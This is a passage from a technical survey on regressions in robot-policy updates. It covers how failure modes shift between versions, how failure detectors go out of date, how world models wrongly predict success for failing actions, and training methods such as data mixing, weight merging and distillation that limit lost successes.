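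| Opens the lid but does not finish | 24% | 48% | 79% |
| Reaches the lid | 49% | 88% | 97% |
| Fails at the lid, among attempts that reach it | about half | 45% | 19% |
| Full success | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After the first update, lid failures rose from 24% to 40% of attempts, entirely because more attempts reached the lid. Among attempts that reached it, the failure rate fell from about half to 45%, so the policy had not become worse at opening lids. If that rate had stayed at 50%, lid failures would have risen to 44% of all attempts, slightly more than the 40% observed, because 88% of attempts now reached the lid.

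The second update did improve the policy's skill at the lid. Almost every attempt now reached the lid, and only 19% of those failed there. The share of attempts that ended at the sausage or later rose again, from 48% to 79%. In all three versions, every attempt that opened the lid failed afterwards, so the update exposed these later failures rather than creating them, at least as a group. The figures cannot show whether the robot fails with the sausage in the same way each time.

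Full success stayed at zero because no version completed the last steps. The average share of goal conditions met rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 and then 0.09, since it counts only conditions that hold at the end. The updates do not yet help an owner who wants canned meat, but developers can see from the table that both updates worked and that the next one should deal with the sausage.

The figures come from few attempts. The starting policy's percentages do not match whole numbers out of 40, so its exact counts are unclear. Roughly 20 attempts reached the lid at the start and 35 after round one, so a fall from about half to 45% could easily be chance. The later fall, from about 16 of 35 to 7 of 39, is much harder to explain by chance. If the attempts that newly reached the lid began in harder positions, the policy may have improved more than these rates suggest.

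### Outdated detectors

A detector written for one version may fail to recognise the next version's mistakes. For example, a program might detect a missed grasp by looking for a closed gripper next to a cup that has not moved. If the new version knocks the cup over before closing the gripper, the program finds nothing. *RoboCoEvo* measured this problem by checking how often the detectors assigned a failed rollout to the correct mode:

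| Benchmark | First detectors on the starting policy | Same detectors after round 1 | Revised detectors after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 94% | 72% | 94% |

The recovery programs became outdated as well. Together, the detectors and recovery programs found and repaired 67% to 94% of the failure states before the update, but 27% to 47% when used unchanged after round one. Zhang and colleagues saw a related loss of accuracy when they trained a failure monitor on one policy and tested it on another.

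A list of failure modes compiled before the update therefore undercounts relocated failures. It can show that known failures have become rarer, but it omits any mode that appeared with the update. It can also overstate the repair if an old failure has changed just enough that its detector no longer catches it.

This matters for RoboCoEvo's own results, because the paper used the first detectors to count the policy's failures after round one. On RoboTwin, targeted failures must have fallen from 18.8% of attempts even if the detectors missed many of them, because all failures together made up 10.0% after the update. The same holds for RoboCasa, where targeted failures made up 17.6% of attempts before the update and all failures made up 11.3% after it. On BEHAVIOR-1K, however, 70.9% of attempts failed after round one, more than the 62.9% that had failed with a targeted mode at the start. The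 measured drop in targeted failures, from 62.9% to 54.2%, so depends on how well the first detectors worked.

Some failures were probably counted under the wrong mode, which makes the counts for individual modes less reliable than the totals. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the old detectors misjudged 46% of the updated policy's failed rollouts, but only about 24% of the failures in the test counted as unexplained. Although the two figures come from different rollouts, the gap suggests that many failures were mislabeled.

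### A procedure for comparing failure modes

Before comparing versions, developers need one rule for labelling failures. In the household study with 100 attempts, Wang and colleagues assign each failed attempt to the earliest error that the robot never corrected. If the robot misses a cup and later fails to place it because its hand is empty, that counts as a grasp failure. If it catches the cup on a second try and then drops it, that counts as a placement failure. This rule leaves out the first miss in the second case, so a regression record should list corrected errors separately.

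The people who check the labels should not know which version of the policy they are watching. In the same study, three reviewers relabelled 30 failures without knowing which tools the robot had used, and the majority agreed with the original label in 27 cases. Most disagreements concerned similar errors, such as a poor grasp and a poor placement. Developers should be cautious when failures appear to move between two modes that reviewers often confuse.

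The next step is to apply the old and the new detectors to both versions:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old detectors | How common the known modes were | Whether the known modes have become rarer |
| New detectors | Whether the "new" modes already existed | How common the current modes are |

Developers often leave out the lower left cell, but they need it to tell an exposed failure from a new one. Suppose the new detectors detect a dropped cup in 25% of the updated robot's attempts that reach the shelf. If the old version also dropped the cup in 25% of the attempts that reached the shelf, the update exposed an existing failure. If the old version reached the shelf 60 times and never dropped the cup, the failure is probably new.

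*RoboCoEvo* applied the first detectors to the starting policy and its successor, and the revised detectors to the policies before and after round two. It does not report how often the revised detectors fire on the starting policy. Because the detectors work on recordings, checking this would need no new rollouts if developers have kept the simulator states. On a physical robot, the recordings must include whatever later detectors need, such as the positions of objects that seemed irrelevant at the time.

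Every table of failure modes also needs an "unexplained" class for failures that no detector recognises. After each update, a person should watch a sample of these and a sample of the labelled failures, because wrong labels are as misleading as missing ones. If the unexplained class grows, developers should write new detectors and run them on both versions of the policy before claiming a repair. Even if the class stays the same size, new unexplained failures can have replaced old ones.

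Developers then run the detectors on the original failures, the sibling cases, and tasks the update did not target. They should check the sibling cases for replaced failures as well as passes, because a robot that learned a new movement for one layout may use it in other layouts where it does not work.

For each group, developers compare the whole distribution of outcome classes, including success and unexplained failure. They can also split each failure class by confidence level, for example into "missed grasp, above the threshold" and "missed grasp, below the threshold". If one class shrinks, one or more of the others must grow, so it is difficult to report a repair without also reporting which outcomes replaced the failures.

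Totals alone still don't show every change between classes. In the household study, the totals for success, planning, navigation and handling show that at least 32 of the 100 attempts changed class, while the paired table shows that 45 did. Two previously successful attempts became failures, one in navigation and one in handling, but neither is visible in the totals because the other changes were much larger.

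Some of those 45 attempts might have changed class even without the new tools. Developers can estimate how many by making the same table for two runs of the old version. They can use the paired tests to check whether a class grew more between versions than between those two runs.

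## World models that predict success for failing actions, and how to test their repair

Developers can also test a policy without a robot or a physics simulator by running it inside a world model. Nobody has to reset a scene or build a copy of the workspace by hand, so developers can practically compare two versions on thousands of cases. But the results are useful only if the world model predicts failure when the policy's actions would fail in reality, and current models often predict success instead.

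### How a world model can approve a failing policy

The test begins with an image of the starting scene. The policy chooses actions, the world model predicts what the cameras would then record, and the policy uses the predicted images to choose its next actions. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges from the generated video whether the task succeeded.

Suppose the policy misses the blue cup, but the world model predicts a cup in the gripper. The policy then continues to the shelf as if the grasp had worked, and the predicted video ends with the cup in the right place.

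These false successes distort success rates in the same way as an automatic judge's mistakes. If the world model shows every real success correctly but turns 30% of real failures into successes, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time appears to succeed 58% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to reach 86%. The weaker policy gains more, so a real difference of 40 percentage points shrinks to 28.

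*DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models on three simulated two-armed tasks, using 240 action sequences from four VLAs, and found that they predicted success for failing actions. For the comparison models, the best-fit line between the true success rate x and the apparent rate y was y = 0.919x + 0.087. On that line, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed in about 9% of attempts, and one that always succeeds would score about 100%. Most of the excess came from failed grasps that the models showed as successful. The average error was 12.9 points for these models and 7.1 for DreamTrue's own. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared world models with physical robots and also found that several often overestimated success.

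The automatic judge can add to the world model's error. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the judge was more lenient than people. GPT-4o scored three videos 4 or 5 out of 5, meaning near success or success, although the scene had hardly changed.

As with an automatic judge, an update can also change how many failures go unnoticed. Here is an invented world model that turns 80% of missed grasps into successes but only 20% of knocked-over cups:

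| In 100 attempts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grasps | 10 | 30 |
| Knocked-over cups | 20 | 5 |
| Real failures | 30 | 35 |
| Failures in the world model | 18 | 10 |

The update makes the policy worse, but almost half of the failures disappear in the world model's predictions. The update has shifted failures to a mode where the world model wrongly predicts success.

### MiraBench

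Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested 12 world-model configurations for this bias. They altered successful action sequences in six ways that should make them fail: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, shaking on contact, a tilted wrist and an overshoot on the approach. "Optimism bias" is the share of these altered sequences for which the model still predicts success, and "failure preservation" is the remainder. The benchmark also checks whether the models' videos obey basic physics and follow normal commands.

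Vision-language models judged the videos by majority vote over seven frames from late in each video. Yang and colleagues compared such automatic judgments with 16,704 human judgments of 906 videos and found more than 85% agreement.

The results for DreamDojo, a world model that comes in two sizes, show why developers need to test failures separately. GR-1 is a humanoid robot whose recordings consist mainly of successful demonstrations:

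| World model | Normal tasks completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion weights | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| The same after training on GR-1 data | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion weights | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| The same after training on GR-1 data | 92.0% | 12.8% |

The extra training made the smaller model far better at following normal commands but cut its failure-preservation score from 48.7% to 23.1%. A test on successful demonstrations would have shown only the improvement. The larger model was no better at predicting failures. Most of the failure-preservation scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model, so the smaller model probably went from 19 cases to 9.

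The video model Wan 2.1 had the highest failure preservation, 87.2%, but in a pilot study people judged only 6.9% of its videos physically plausible. A model that seldom produces a recognisable success can score well on this measure without modelling how actions fail.

### WorldFailBench

A world model can also predict the right number of failures but the wrong kind. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with a reference simulator on 20 two-armed RoboTwin tasks. They ran five policies 50 times on each task and labelled each failure by its type and the step at which it occurred. They also ran the simulator again to measure how much the results vary by chance.

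The world models' rates of planning errors (such as choosing the wrong object) and execution errors (such as dropping the right one) were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, while the two simulator runs differed by 6.1 points.

The steps at which policies failed were even harder to predict. DW05, the world model that best tracked which policies succeeded more often, had an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator on that measure, but only 0.05 on the rates of failure at each step. Repeated simulator runs reached 0.94 and 0.90 on the same two measures.

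In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, it failed at those steps in 6% and 46% of attempts. *WorldFailBench* does not establish the cause, but DreamDojo could produce this shift by wrongly completing failed grasps, so that more attempts reach the placing step and fail there. A developer who tested the old version in the simulator and the new one in DreamDojo would see failures move from grasping to placing even if the policy had not changed.

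The benchmark also tests whether world models predict when a small change in the scene will make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized an object in steps and looked for neighbouring conditions where the policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs, then remeasured the success rates with new random seeds so that chance results in the search would not exaggerate the differences.

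The world models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's real success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Each world-model success rate came from ten runs, so individual predictions are rough, but chance alone would not make nearly all the predicted changes too small.

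### CureWM's training data

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method called CureWM, which is motivated by a weakness in ordinary training data. If every scene appears with only one action, a model can fit the outcomes equally well from the scene alone.

Pairing two actions from the same scene, one that succeeds and one that fails, removes this shortcut. A model that ignores the action must give both the same chance of success. Its total log loss for the pair is lowest at 50%, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. The argument applies to a simplified model and does not prove that real networks take the shortcut.

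CureWM creates such contrasts in three steps:

1. It takes a successful demonstration and changes the actions from a chosen moment onwards, using MiraBench's six kinds of change at several severities. The earlier actions stay the same.
2. It executes every changed sequence in a simulator or on a robot and records whether the task succeeds.
3. It fine-tunes the world model on the failures and the surviving successes, together with the original training data. The network's design and training objective stay the same.

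The second step matters because many changed actions still succeed. When Xu and colleagues executed 1,680 changed sequences from the LIBERO-Goal suite, 1,196 succeeded, including 178 of the 336 at the highest severity. MiraBench assumes that its changed actions fail, but the two studies use different robots and severity scales, so these results do not show how many of MiraBench's assumed failures would have succeeded.

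For LIBERO, the researchers added 242 failures and 580 successes to 2,000 existing records. They repaired Cosmos Policy, a single network that chooses actions, predicts future images and estimates the value of an action. Let V(x, a) be the value it predicts for action sequence a in situation x. Value optimism is the share of sequences known to fail for which V is above 0.5. The success-failure value gap is

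(1/N) Σ [V(xᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − V(xᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where aᵢ⁺ succeeds, aᵢ⁻ fails, and N is the number of pairs. If successful actions have an average value of 0.6 and failing ones 0.4, the gap is 0.2. A false alarm is a successful sequence with a value of 0.5 or less.

### Why lower optimism is not enough

The table compares CureWM with the same model fine-tuned for just as long on the original data. AUROC again measures how well the values rank successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance. The changed sequences used for training came only from the Goal suite.

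| LIBERO suite | Value optimism | Value gap | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On Goal, the repaired model is clearly better at distinguishing successes from failures, but it also mislabels more successes as failures. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts. At these rates, the repaired model would detect about 35 of the failures instead of 10, but false alarms would rise from about 295 to 361.

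The 30.2% is the lowest result among four independently trained CureWM models, which averaged 37.9%. The original training data included most of the test demonstrations in unchanged form. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations outside that data, and optimism on those fell from 28.3% to 11.3%.

Low optimism can be misleading, as it was on LIBERO-10, where the model gave almost every sequence a low value. It rarely approved a failure, but it also rejected 99.4% of the successes. Developers could get the same result from any model by subtracting a large enough constant from all its values, which would reduce optimism to zero but leave the value gap and AUROC unchanged.

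Bad training labels have a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues labelled all the changed sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, optimism on the training failures fell to 10.3%, lower than CureWM's 16.9%. But successful actions had an average value of only 0.147, and optimism on new failures was 57.9%, almost twice CureWM's.

The source of the failures matters as well. In a shorter experiment, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from the policy's own rollouts and another on 140 failures made by changing demonstrations. Both also learned from the same successful sequences:

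| Added failures | Value optimism | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data only) | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| From the policy's rollouts | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| From changed demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures lowered the values the model predicted for all actions, whereas the changed demonstrations mainly lowered the values of failing actions. But the test failures came from the same six kinds of change as those demonstrations, which may have favoured the model trained on them, so the experiment does not show that a policy's own failures are useless.

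### Where CureWM's errors moved

The extra false alarms on Goal came mostly from successful sequences with a tilted wrist, for which the false-alarm rate rose from 35.0% to 68.4%. The rate rose by less than five percentage points for each of the other kinds of change. The model had become better at ranking wrist-tilt sequences, but it gave most of them low values, including most of the successful ones.

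Xu and colleagues also left one kind of change at a time out of the added training data, then tested the model on failures of that kind. They trained two models for each. These are the numbers of failures that still received a value above 0.5, with both test groups combined:

| Kind of change left out | Failures tested | Before repair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | 56 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
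| Early release | 67 | 48 | 22 | 27 |
| Shaking on contact | 32 | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| Tilted wrist | 57 | 39 | 41 | 41 |

The repair carried over well to weak grips and early releases, but barely to shaking and not to tilted wrists. A test with only familiar kinds of failure would not have shown this difference.

Even when wrist tilts were in the training data, the repair corrected the predicted values much more than the predicted images. On 49 wrist-tilt failures, value optimism fell from 93.9% to 24.5%, but the share of predicted images that looked more like success fell only from 100% to 81.6%. In a closed-loop test, the policy responds to those images, so it could still continue with an empty gripper even though the same network assigns its actions a low value.

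The repair could also damage the robot's behaviour, because Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and to choose actions. Xu and colleagues repaired a version for RoboCasa's kitchen tasks, first with changed grasping sequences only, then with drawer and door sequences added. They tested control on opening a drawer and closing a double door:

| Added training data | Training steps | AUROC | Value gap | Drawer opened | Door closed |
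|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | – | 0.634 | 0.017 | 28/30 | 30/30 |
| Grasping | 5,000 | 0.674 | 0.067 | 17/30 | 23/30 |
| Grasping | 20,000 | 0.677 | 0.034 | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Grasping, drawers and doors | 5,000 | 0.839 | 0.030 | 25/30 | 26/30 |
| Grasping, drawers and doors | 20,000 | 0.780 | 0.019 | 25/30 | 28/30 |

After 5,000 steps on the grasping data, the value gap had almost quadrupled, but the robot had become much worse at two tasks that the data did not cover, the drawer (p of about 0.002, Fisher's exact test) and the door (p of about 0.01). With longer training, both success rates nearly recovered, but the value gap halved. A developer who chose the version with the largest gap would have picked the one with the worst control.

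Learning to imitate the failed actions was probably one cause. When Xu and colleagues trained on the grasping data without this imitation, the robot closed the door in all 30 attempts and opened the drawer in 20 after 5,000 training steps. The value gap in this experiment is also weaker evidence than the one on LIBERO, because they did not execute the changed actions used to measure it. The gap shows that the predictions responded to the changes, but not that the predictions were correct.

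### Results on a physical robot

For a physical arm that moves a cup, Xu and colleagues repaired the world model Ctrl-World. Because Ctrl-World predicts video but no value, they measured whether each predicted final image was closer to a recorded success or to a recorded failure. In two evaluations with 15 failing sequences each, the model trained only on successes predicted an image closer to success for 27 of the 30 sequences. With CureWM, this happened for 10 of the 30.

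The first evaluation also suggests that the model's scores fell mainly for failing actions, rather than equally for all actions. On a scale where positive scores mean closer to success, the average for failing actions fell from 0.184 to −0.027, while the average for successful actions fell only from 0.249 to 0.224.

Three people judged some of the videos without knowing which model had made each one, and their judgments confirmed the improvement. They saw success in 8 of 15 failing sequences before the repair and in none after it, while the image measure gave higher counts of 13 and 6.

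CureWM's training set had 145 trajectories and the comparison model's had 31, so part of the gain may come from the amount of data. Repairing the model on the cup task did not improve its predictions for picking up a cube, which required failures from the cube task.

### Checks for a repaired world model

A test of a repair should cover both successes and failures, because improving predictions of failure can worsen predictions of success. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a small trade-off of this kind in *Beyond the Happy Path*. They trained a world model on simulated grasps and measured the distance in the image between objects' predicted and true positions. Replacing half of the successful examples with failed contacts reduced the error on failed contacts from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels, but raised the error on successful holds from 7.1 to 7.3 pixels.

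The full method, WorldReforge, also gives extra weight to the object and the area around it, and trains the network to follow points on the object's surface. It reduced the object error of the world model Cosmos3 Nano from 9.1 to 6.5 pixels. With DreamDojo, the object error rose from 9.6 to 11.6 pixels, although the gripper error fell from 9.5 to 7.6. An average over the whole image could have hidden this rise.

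Zhao and colleagues also test directly whether a model responds to actions. They take two recordings, A and B, that start from the same image but use different actions, and calculate the average of

[(B̂ − Â) − (B − A)]²

over all pixels, where Â and B̂ are the predictions. A model that ignores the action predicts no difference between A and B. Simply copying the starting image scored 6.1 on this measure (in thousandths), the original Cosmos3 Nano scored 7.4, and WorldReforge lowered that to 4.2. This check needs no success threshold, so a general shift towards pessimism cannot improve the result.

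Developers should also hold out whole families of failures from training, not just new examples of familiar ones. The effect of leaving out a family can depend on what is measured. When Zhao and colleagues left out shifted, rotated or badly timed grasps while keeping the total amount of training data fixed, gripper predictions for the missing family got worse, but object predictions did not.

A repair should be tested on the task it is meant to improve. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a failure-aware world model to train a policy, so they measure both prediction and task success. They match successful and failed attempts that look alike around the moment of failure, then train the world model to tell them apart. This raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.85 near the failure but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60 early in the attempt. Success on 12 RoboTwin tasks rose from 83.0% to 85.7%.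 On a physical robot, the policy succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts, compared with 7 for π0.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A world model used as a test bench has to evaluate policies correctly. Xu and colleagues did not test whether CureWM ranks policies better, and Zhao and colleagues leave closed-loop control to future work. Developers therefore need to compare at least two policy versions on the robot and in the repaired world model, as they would with a simulated suite, and check whether the same failure modes become more or less common in both settings. They also have to rerun the old policy in the repaired world model, because if the repair made the model stricter, comparing the old policy's earlier scores with the new policy's scores can make a better policy look worse.

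## Why an update moves failures, and training methods that limit it

Training Cosmos Policy on CureWM data that contained only grasping made it worse at opening a drawer. Because all of a policy's behaviours share the same weights, an update can change behaviour that its training examples don't cover. It can overwrite an old skill or teach the policy to rely on a different misleading cue. In reinforcement learning, an update can also push a task's success rate so low that the policy no longer gets any reward for that task. Most remedies keep the new version close to the old one in some way, which can also limit what it learns.

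### Overwriting of earlier skills

In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with a version of π0 trained on 117 simulated LIBERO tasks. They fine-tuned it on one new task at a time, such as putting a pot on a stove, with about 45 demonstrations. They tested the policy on each new task in familiar scenes and in scenes with moved objects, added objects or new backgrounds. They also retested it on 20 of the original tasks.

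The longer Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned the policy, the worse it became at the original tasks. Its success on the new task in familiar scenes rose at first but fell when training went on too long. At every stage it did much worse in changed scenes than in familiar ones. Careful tuning of the learning rate and the number of training steps did not solve the problem. Yadav and colleagues think the policy probably memorised the few demonstrations and could not recover from small mistakes that were not in them.

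This kind of training does not protect performance on the old tasks, because behaviour cloning minimises the average error on the new demonstrations alone. A change in the weights that slightly improves the pot task but ruins drawer opening therefore still lowers the training error.

### One shortcut replacing another

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason the action is right. In one F4R experiment, a policy had learned to put a block in a drawer and close it. When the drawer stood at a different angle than in the demonstrations, the policy failed all 20 attempts. Yu and colleagues conclude that it had learned movements for one orientation instead of how a drawer moves.

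A policy retrained to remove one shortcut may come to rely on another. Suppose the target in every demonstration is a blue cup on the left, and the policy has learned to reach left. Developers add demonstrations with the blue cup on the right. Position no longer predicts the target but colour still does, so the retrained policy may reach for anything blue. It would then handle moved cups but fail when the cup is white or a blue bowl is nearby. It may also be confident when it fails, because colour always identified the target in training.

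In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues described this problem for image classifiers. Reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Their work did not involve robots. To check a robot policy for the same problem, developers need cases that change one cue at a time (here, a blue cup on the right and a white cup on the left) and a case that changes both.

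### Collapse under continued reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the successes it happens to achieve. A policy that succeeds at a task half the time will almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts, but one that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all ten about 90% of the time. Once the success rate reaches zero, the policy may never receive a reward for that task again.

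*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) trained SmolVLA on seven long LIBERO tasks at once for 200 rounds, with random noise in the actions to let the policy try new movements. It compared a constant amount of noise with amounts set by a small trained network and by a controller. The controller uses more noise when the situation is unfamiliar and the estimated task value is low, and less when the situation is familiar and the value is high.

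They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate over the last five evaluations, 150 attempts in all, was less than half its starting rate. The starting policy succeeded in 64.8% of attempts. Each method had three training runs:

| Noise | Success rate in each run | Collapsed tasks in each run, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 31.6%, 47.2%, 51.0% | 4, 1, 0 |
| Set by a trained network | 31.7%, 16.9%, 26.2% | 4, 6, 5 |
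| Set by the controller | 58.5%, 56.4%, 58.9% | 0, 0, 0 |

In one run with constant noise, six tasks stayed below half their starting rate for at least two consecutive evaluations, while the seventh temporarily rose above its starting rate. The tasks may have interfered with one another, but Yardımcı and Çoğurcu did not measure whether the tasks' updates conflicted.

The controller used about as much noise on average as the constant setting (0.24 against 0.25), so using less noise overall does not explain its results. In the two runs with usable logs, it applied noise of 0.27 to 0.29 to tasks with low starting success rates and about 0.18 to tasks with high ones.

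This evidence is limited. The difference between two collapses in three runs and none in three has a p-value of 0.40, and even three collapses against none would give 0.10. The controller preserved tasks but did not improve the policy, since no run beat the starting success rate. On eight tasks from other simulated benchmarks, it showed no clear benefit over constant noise and did worse on two.

F4R's results also suggest that reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. In conditions where the starting policy had failed, reinforcement learning without corrective demonstrations raised the average success rate only from 26.25% to 32.5%. Training on corrective demonstrations instead raised it to 83.75%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 90%.

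### F4R's two update cycles

Yu and colleagues also ran two cycles of failure collection and retraining, and tested two tasks on a physical robot after each:

| Task | Start | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a basket | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 62.5% | 75% | 92.5% |

The average rose in both cycles, so it doesn't show that performance on the cup task fell after the first. Yu and colleagues suggest that one targeted update can expose or introduce failures that its training scenes don't cover. They used the new failures in the second cycle.

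However, the fall could easily be due to chance. Their standard test has 20 trials per task, so the fall would be from 12 successes to 10 (p of about 0.75, Fisher's exact test). The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 41 percentage points to a gain of about 21. Testers would need almost 400 rollouts of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 60% to 50%. The later fall in the fruit task, from 100% to 95%, is a difference of one rollout.

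The gains are harder to explain by chance, since successes across both tasks rose from 25 of 40 at the start to 37 of 40 after the second cycle (p ≈ 0.003). The experiment is therefore good evidence that two cycles reduced total failures on these tasks, but very weak evidence that the first cycle moved any failures.

### Mixing old demonstrations with corrections

The simplest remedy is to keep the old demonstrations and train on them together with the corrections. The policy then minimises

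L(θ; old data) + λ L(θ; corrections),

where θ stands for the weights, L is the imitation error, and λ sets how much the corrections count. A change that ruins drawer opening now raises the first term, provided the old data include drawers. F4R uses this formula with real demonstrations as the old data and successful simulated attempts as the corrections. In its reinforcement-learning stage, it adds one tenth of the imitation error on the real demonstrations to the ordinary training objective.

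When Yu and colleagues removed the real demonstrations from both stages, success fell from 93.75% to 85% in the original conditions and from 90% to 86.25% in the failure conditions. These old demonstrations therefore seem mainly to protect existing skills, although the drop in the original conditions, from 75 to 68 successes in 80 trials, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

Mixing in old data requires access to that data, which a developer who fine-tunes another company's policy may not have. It can also slow new learning. When Yadav and colleagues trained a physical robot to wipe a whiteboard, mixing gave slightly lower success in familiar scenes than training on the new task alone. Mixing almost always helped preserve performance on the old tasks, but it did not always help with the new task in changed scenes. It also does not make up for poor corrections, since inconsistent ones lowered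 performance in *RoboCoEvo*.

Old demonstrations also record an operator's actions, not which cases the old policy passed, so a new policy can imitate them well and still produce negative flips.

### Merging old and new weights

Yadav and colleagues propose a method called RETAIN, which averages the weights of the policy before and after fine-tuning:

θ<sub>merged</sub> = (1 − α) θ<sub>old</sub> + α θ<sub>new</sub>.

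If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and α is 0.5, the merged policy uses 0.4. The formula is equivalent to θ<sub>old</sub> + α(θ<sub>new</sub> − θ<sub>old</sub>), so merging changes the weights in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by a smaller amount when α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the policy is unchanged, and with α = 1 it receives the full update.

The RETAIN experiments used a physical arm and about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and about 100 of putting plates in a drying rack. Policies fine-tuned in other ways succeeded in 70% to 80% of attempts in familiar scenes but 30% to 50% in changed ones. In the changed scenes, merged policies succeeded in almost 80% of attempts on the whiteboard and over 60% on the plates. The merged policies also did about as well as the original policy on 44 other real tasks. The best results came from fine-tuning on old and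 new data and then merging.

Merging needs no extra training and doesn't slow the robot down, but developers have to choose α. If α is too low, the policy's success rate on the new task stays near zero. Yadav and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the robot in one changed scene and kept the other changed scenes for the test, so choosing α required extra rollouts.

Merging helped more in changed scenes when the old policy had trained on 76,000 recordings than when it had trained on 20,000. In simulation, merging only the language part of the network worked about as well as merging all of it.

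It is unknown how well RETAIN performs over many updates. Yadav and colleagues added two skills in sequence, first the plates and then the whiteboard, and the final policy did better on both than one trained with mixed data alone. They say they don't fully understand why merging works. Their comparison also uses average success rates, which can hide negative flips.

### Penalising negative flips

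Developers can instead put a limit on negative flips into the training itself. Yan and colleagues introduced a penalty for them in image recognition, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* then wrote the update as a constrained problem:

minimise L(θ<sub>new</sub>) subject to NFR(θ<sub>old</sub>, θ<sub>new</sub>) ≤ C.

Here L is the usual training error, NFR is the negative flip rate, and C is the highest rate the developers will accept. Setting C = 0 allows no lost successes on the chosen cases.

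A network cannot easily train on this constraint directly. A prediction either flips or doesn't, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same and gives no sign of which direction is better. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* therefore replaces the count with the distance D between the two versions' predicted probabilities, and the limit with a penalty:

minimise L(θ<sub>new</sub>) + αD(θ<sub>old</sub>, θ<sub>new</sub>),

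where α sets the strength of the penalty. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

Ordinary distillation copies the old model's mistakes along with its successes. Focal distillation, introduced by Yan and colleagues, gives each example a basic weight and adds more if the old model got it right. With an illustrative basic weight of 1 and an extra weight of 5, an old success counts six times as much as an old failure. Training therefore pushes the new model strongly to keep the old successes while making it easier to correct the failures.

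The table shows updates that retrain the same design. The text results are averages over seven tasks. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks:

| Model | Method | Negative flip rate | Error rate of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ImageNet) | No treatment | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| | Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| | Ensemble | 1.70% | 25.98% |
| Text classifier | No treatment | 4.31% | 15.92% |
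| | Distillation | 2.99% | 14.19% |
| | Ensemble of five | 1.90% | 14.63% |

Distillation caused little loss of accuracy in these tests, but the new versions had no new task to learn. There were also exceptions to the average results. Distillation raised the flip rate from 3.56% to 4.32% on one of the text tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A simpler method, which gives extra weight to examples the old model got right but doesn't copy its outputs, raised the flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07% on photographs of plants and animals. The ensembles had the fewest flips but take far more computation to run, because the one for ImageNet had 187 million weights, compared with 12 million for a single network.

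Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, shows what a strict limit costs when the model does have something new to learn. The model answers multiple-choice questions about images, and the update should teach it to choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. Zhang leaves the model unchanged and adds a veto that can replace its answer with that option. These are the results on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions:

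| Update | Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.63% |
| Veto set to lose no correct answers in calibration | 0 | 61.94% |
| Veto allowed to lose 0.5% in calibration | 8 | 74.05% |
| Veto at its default threshold | 298 | 92.16% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 140 | 87.47% |

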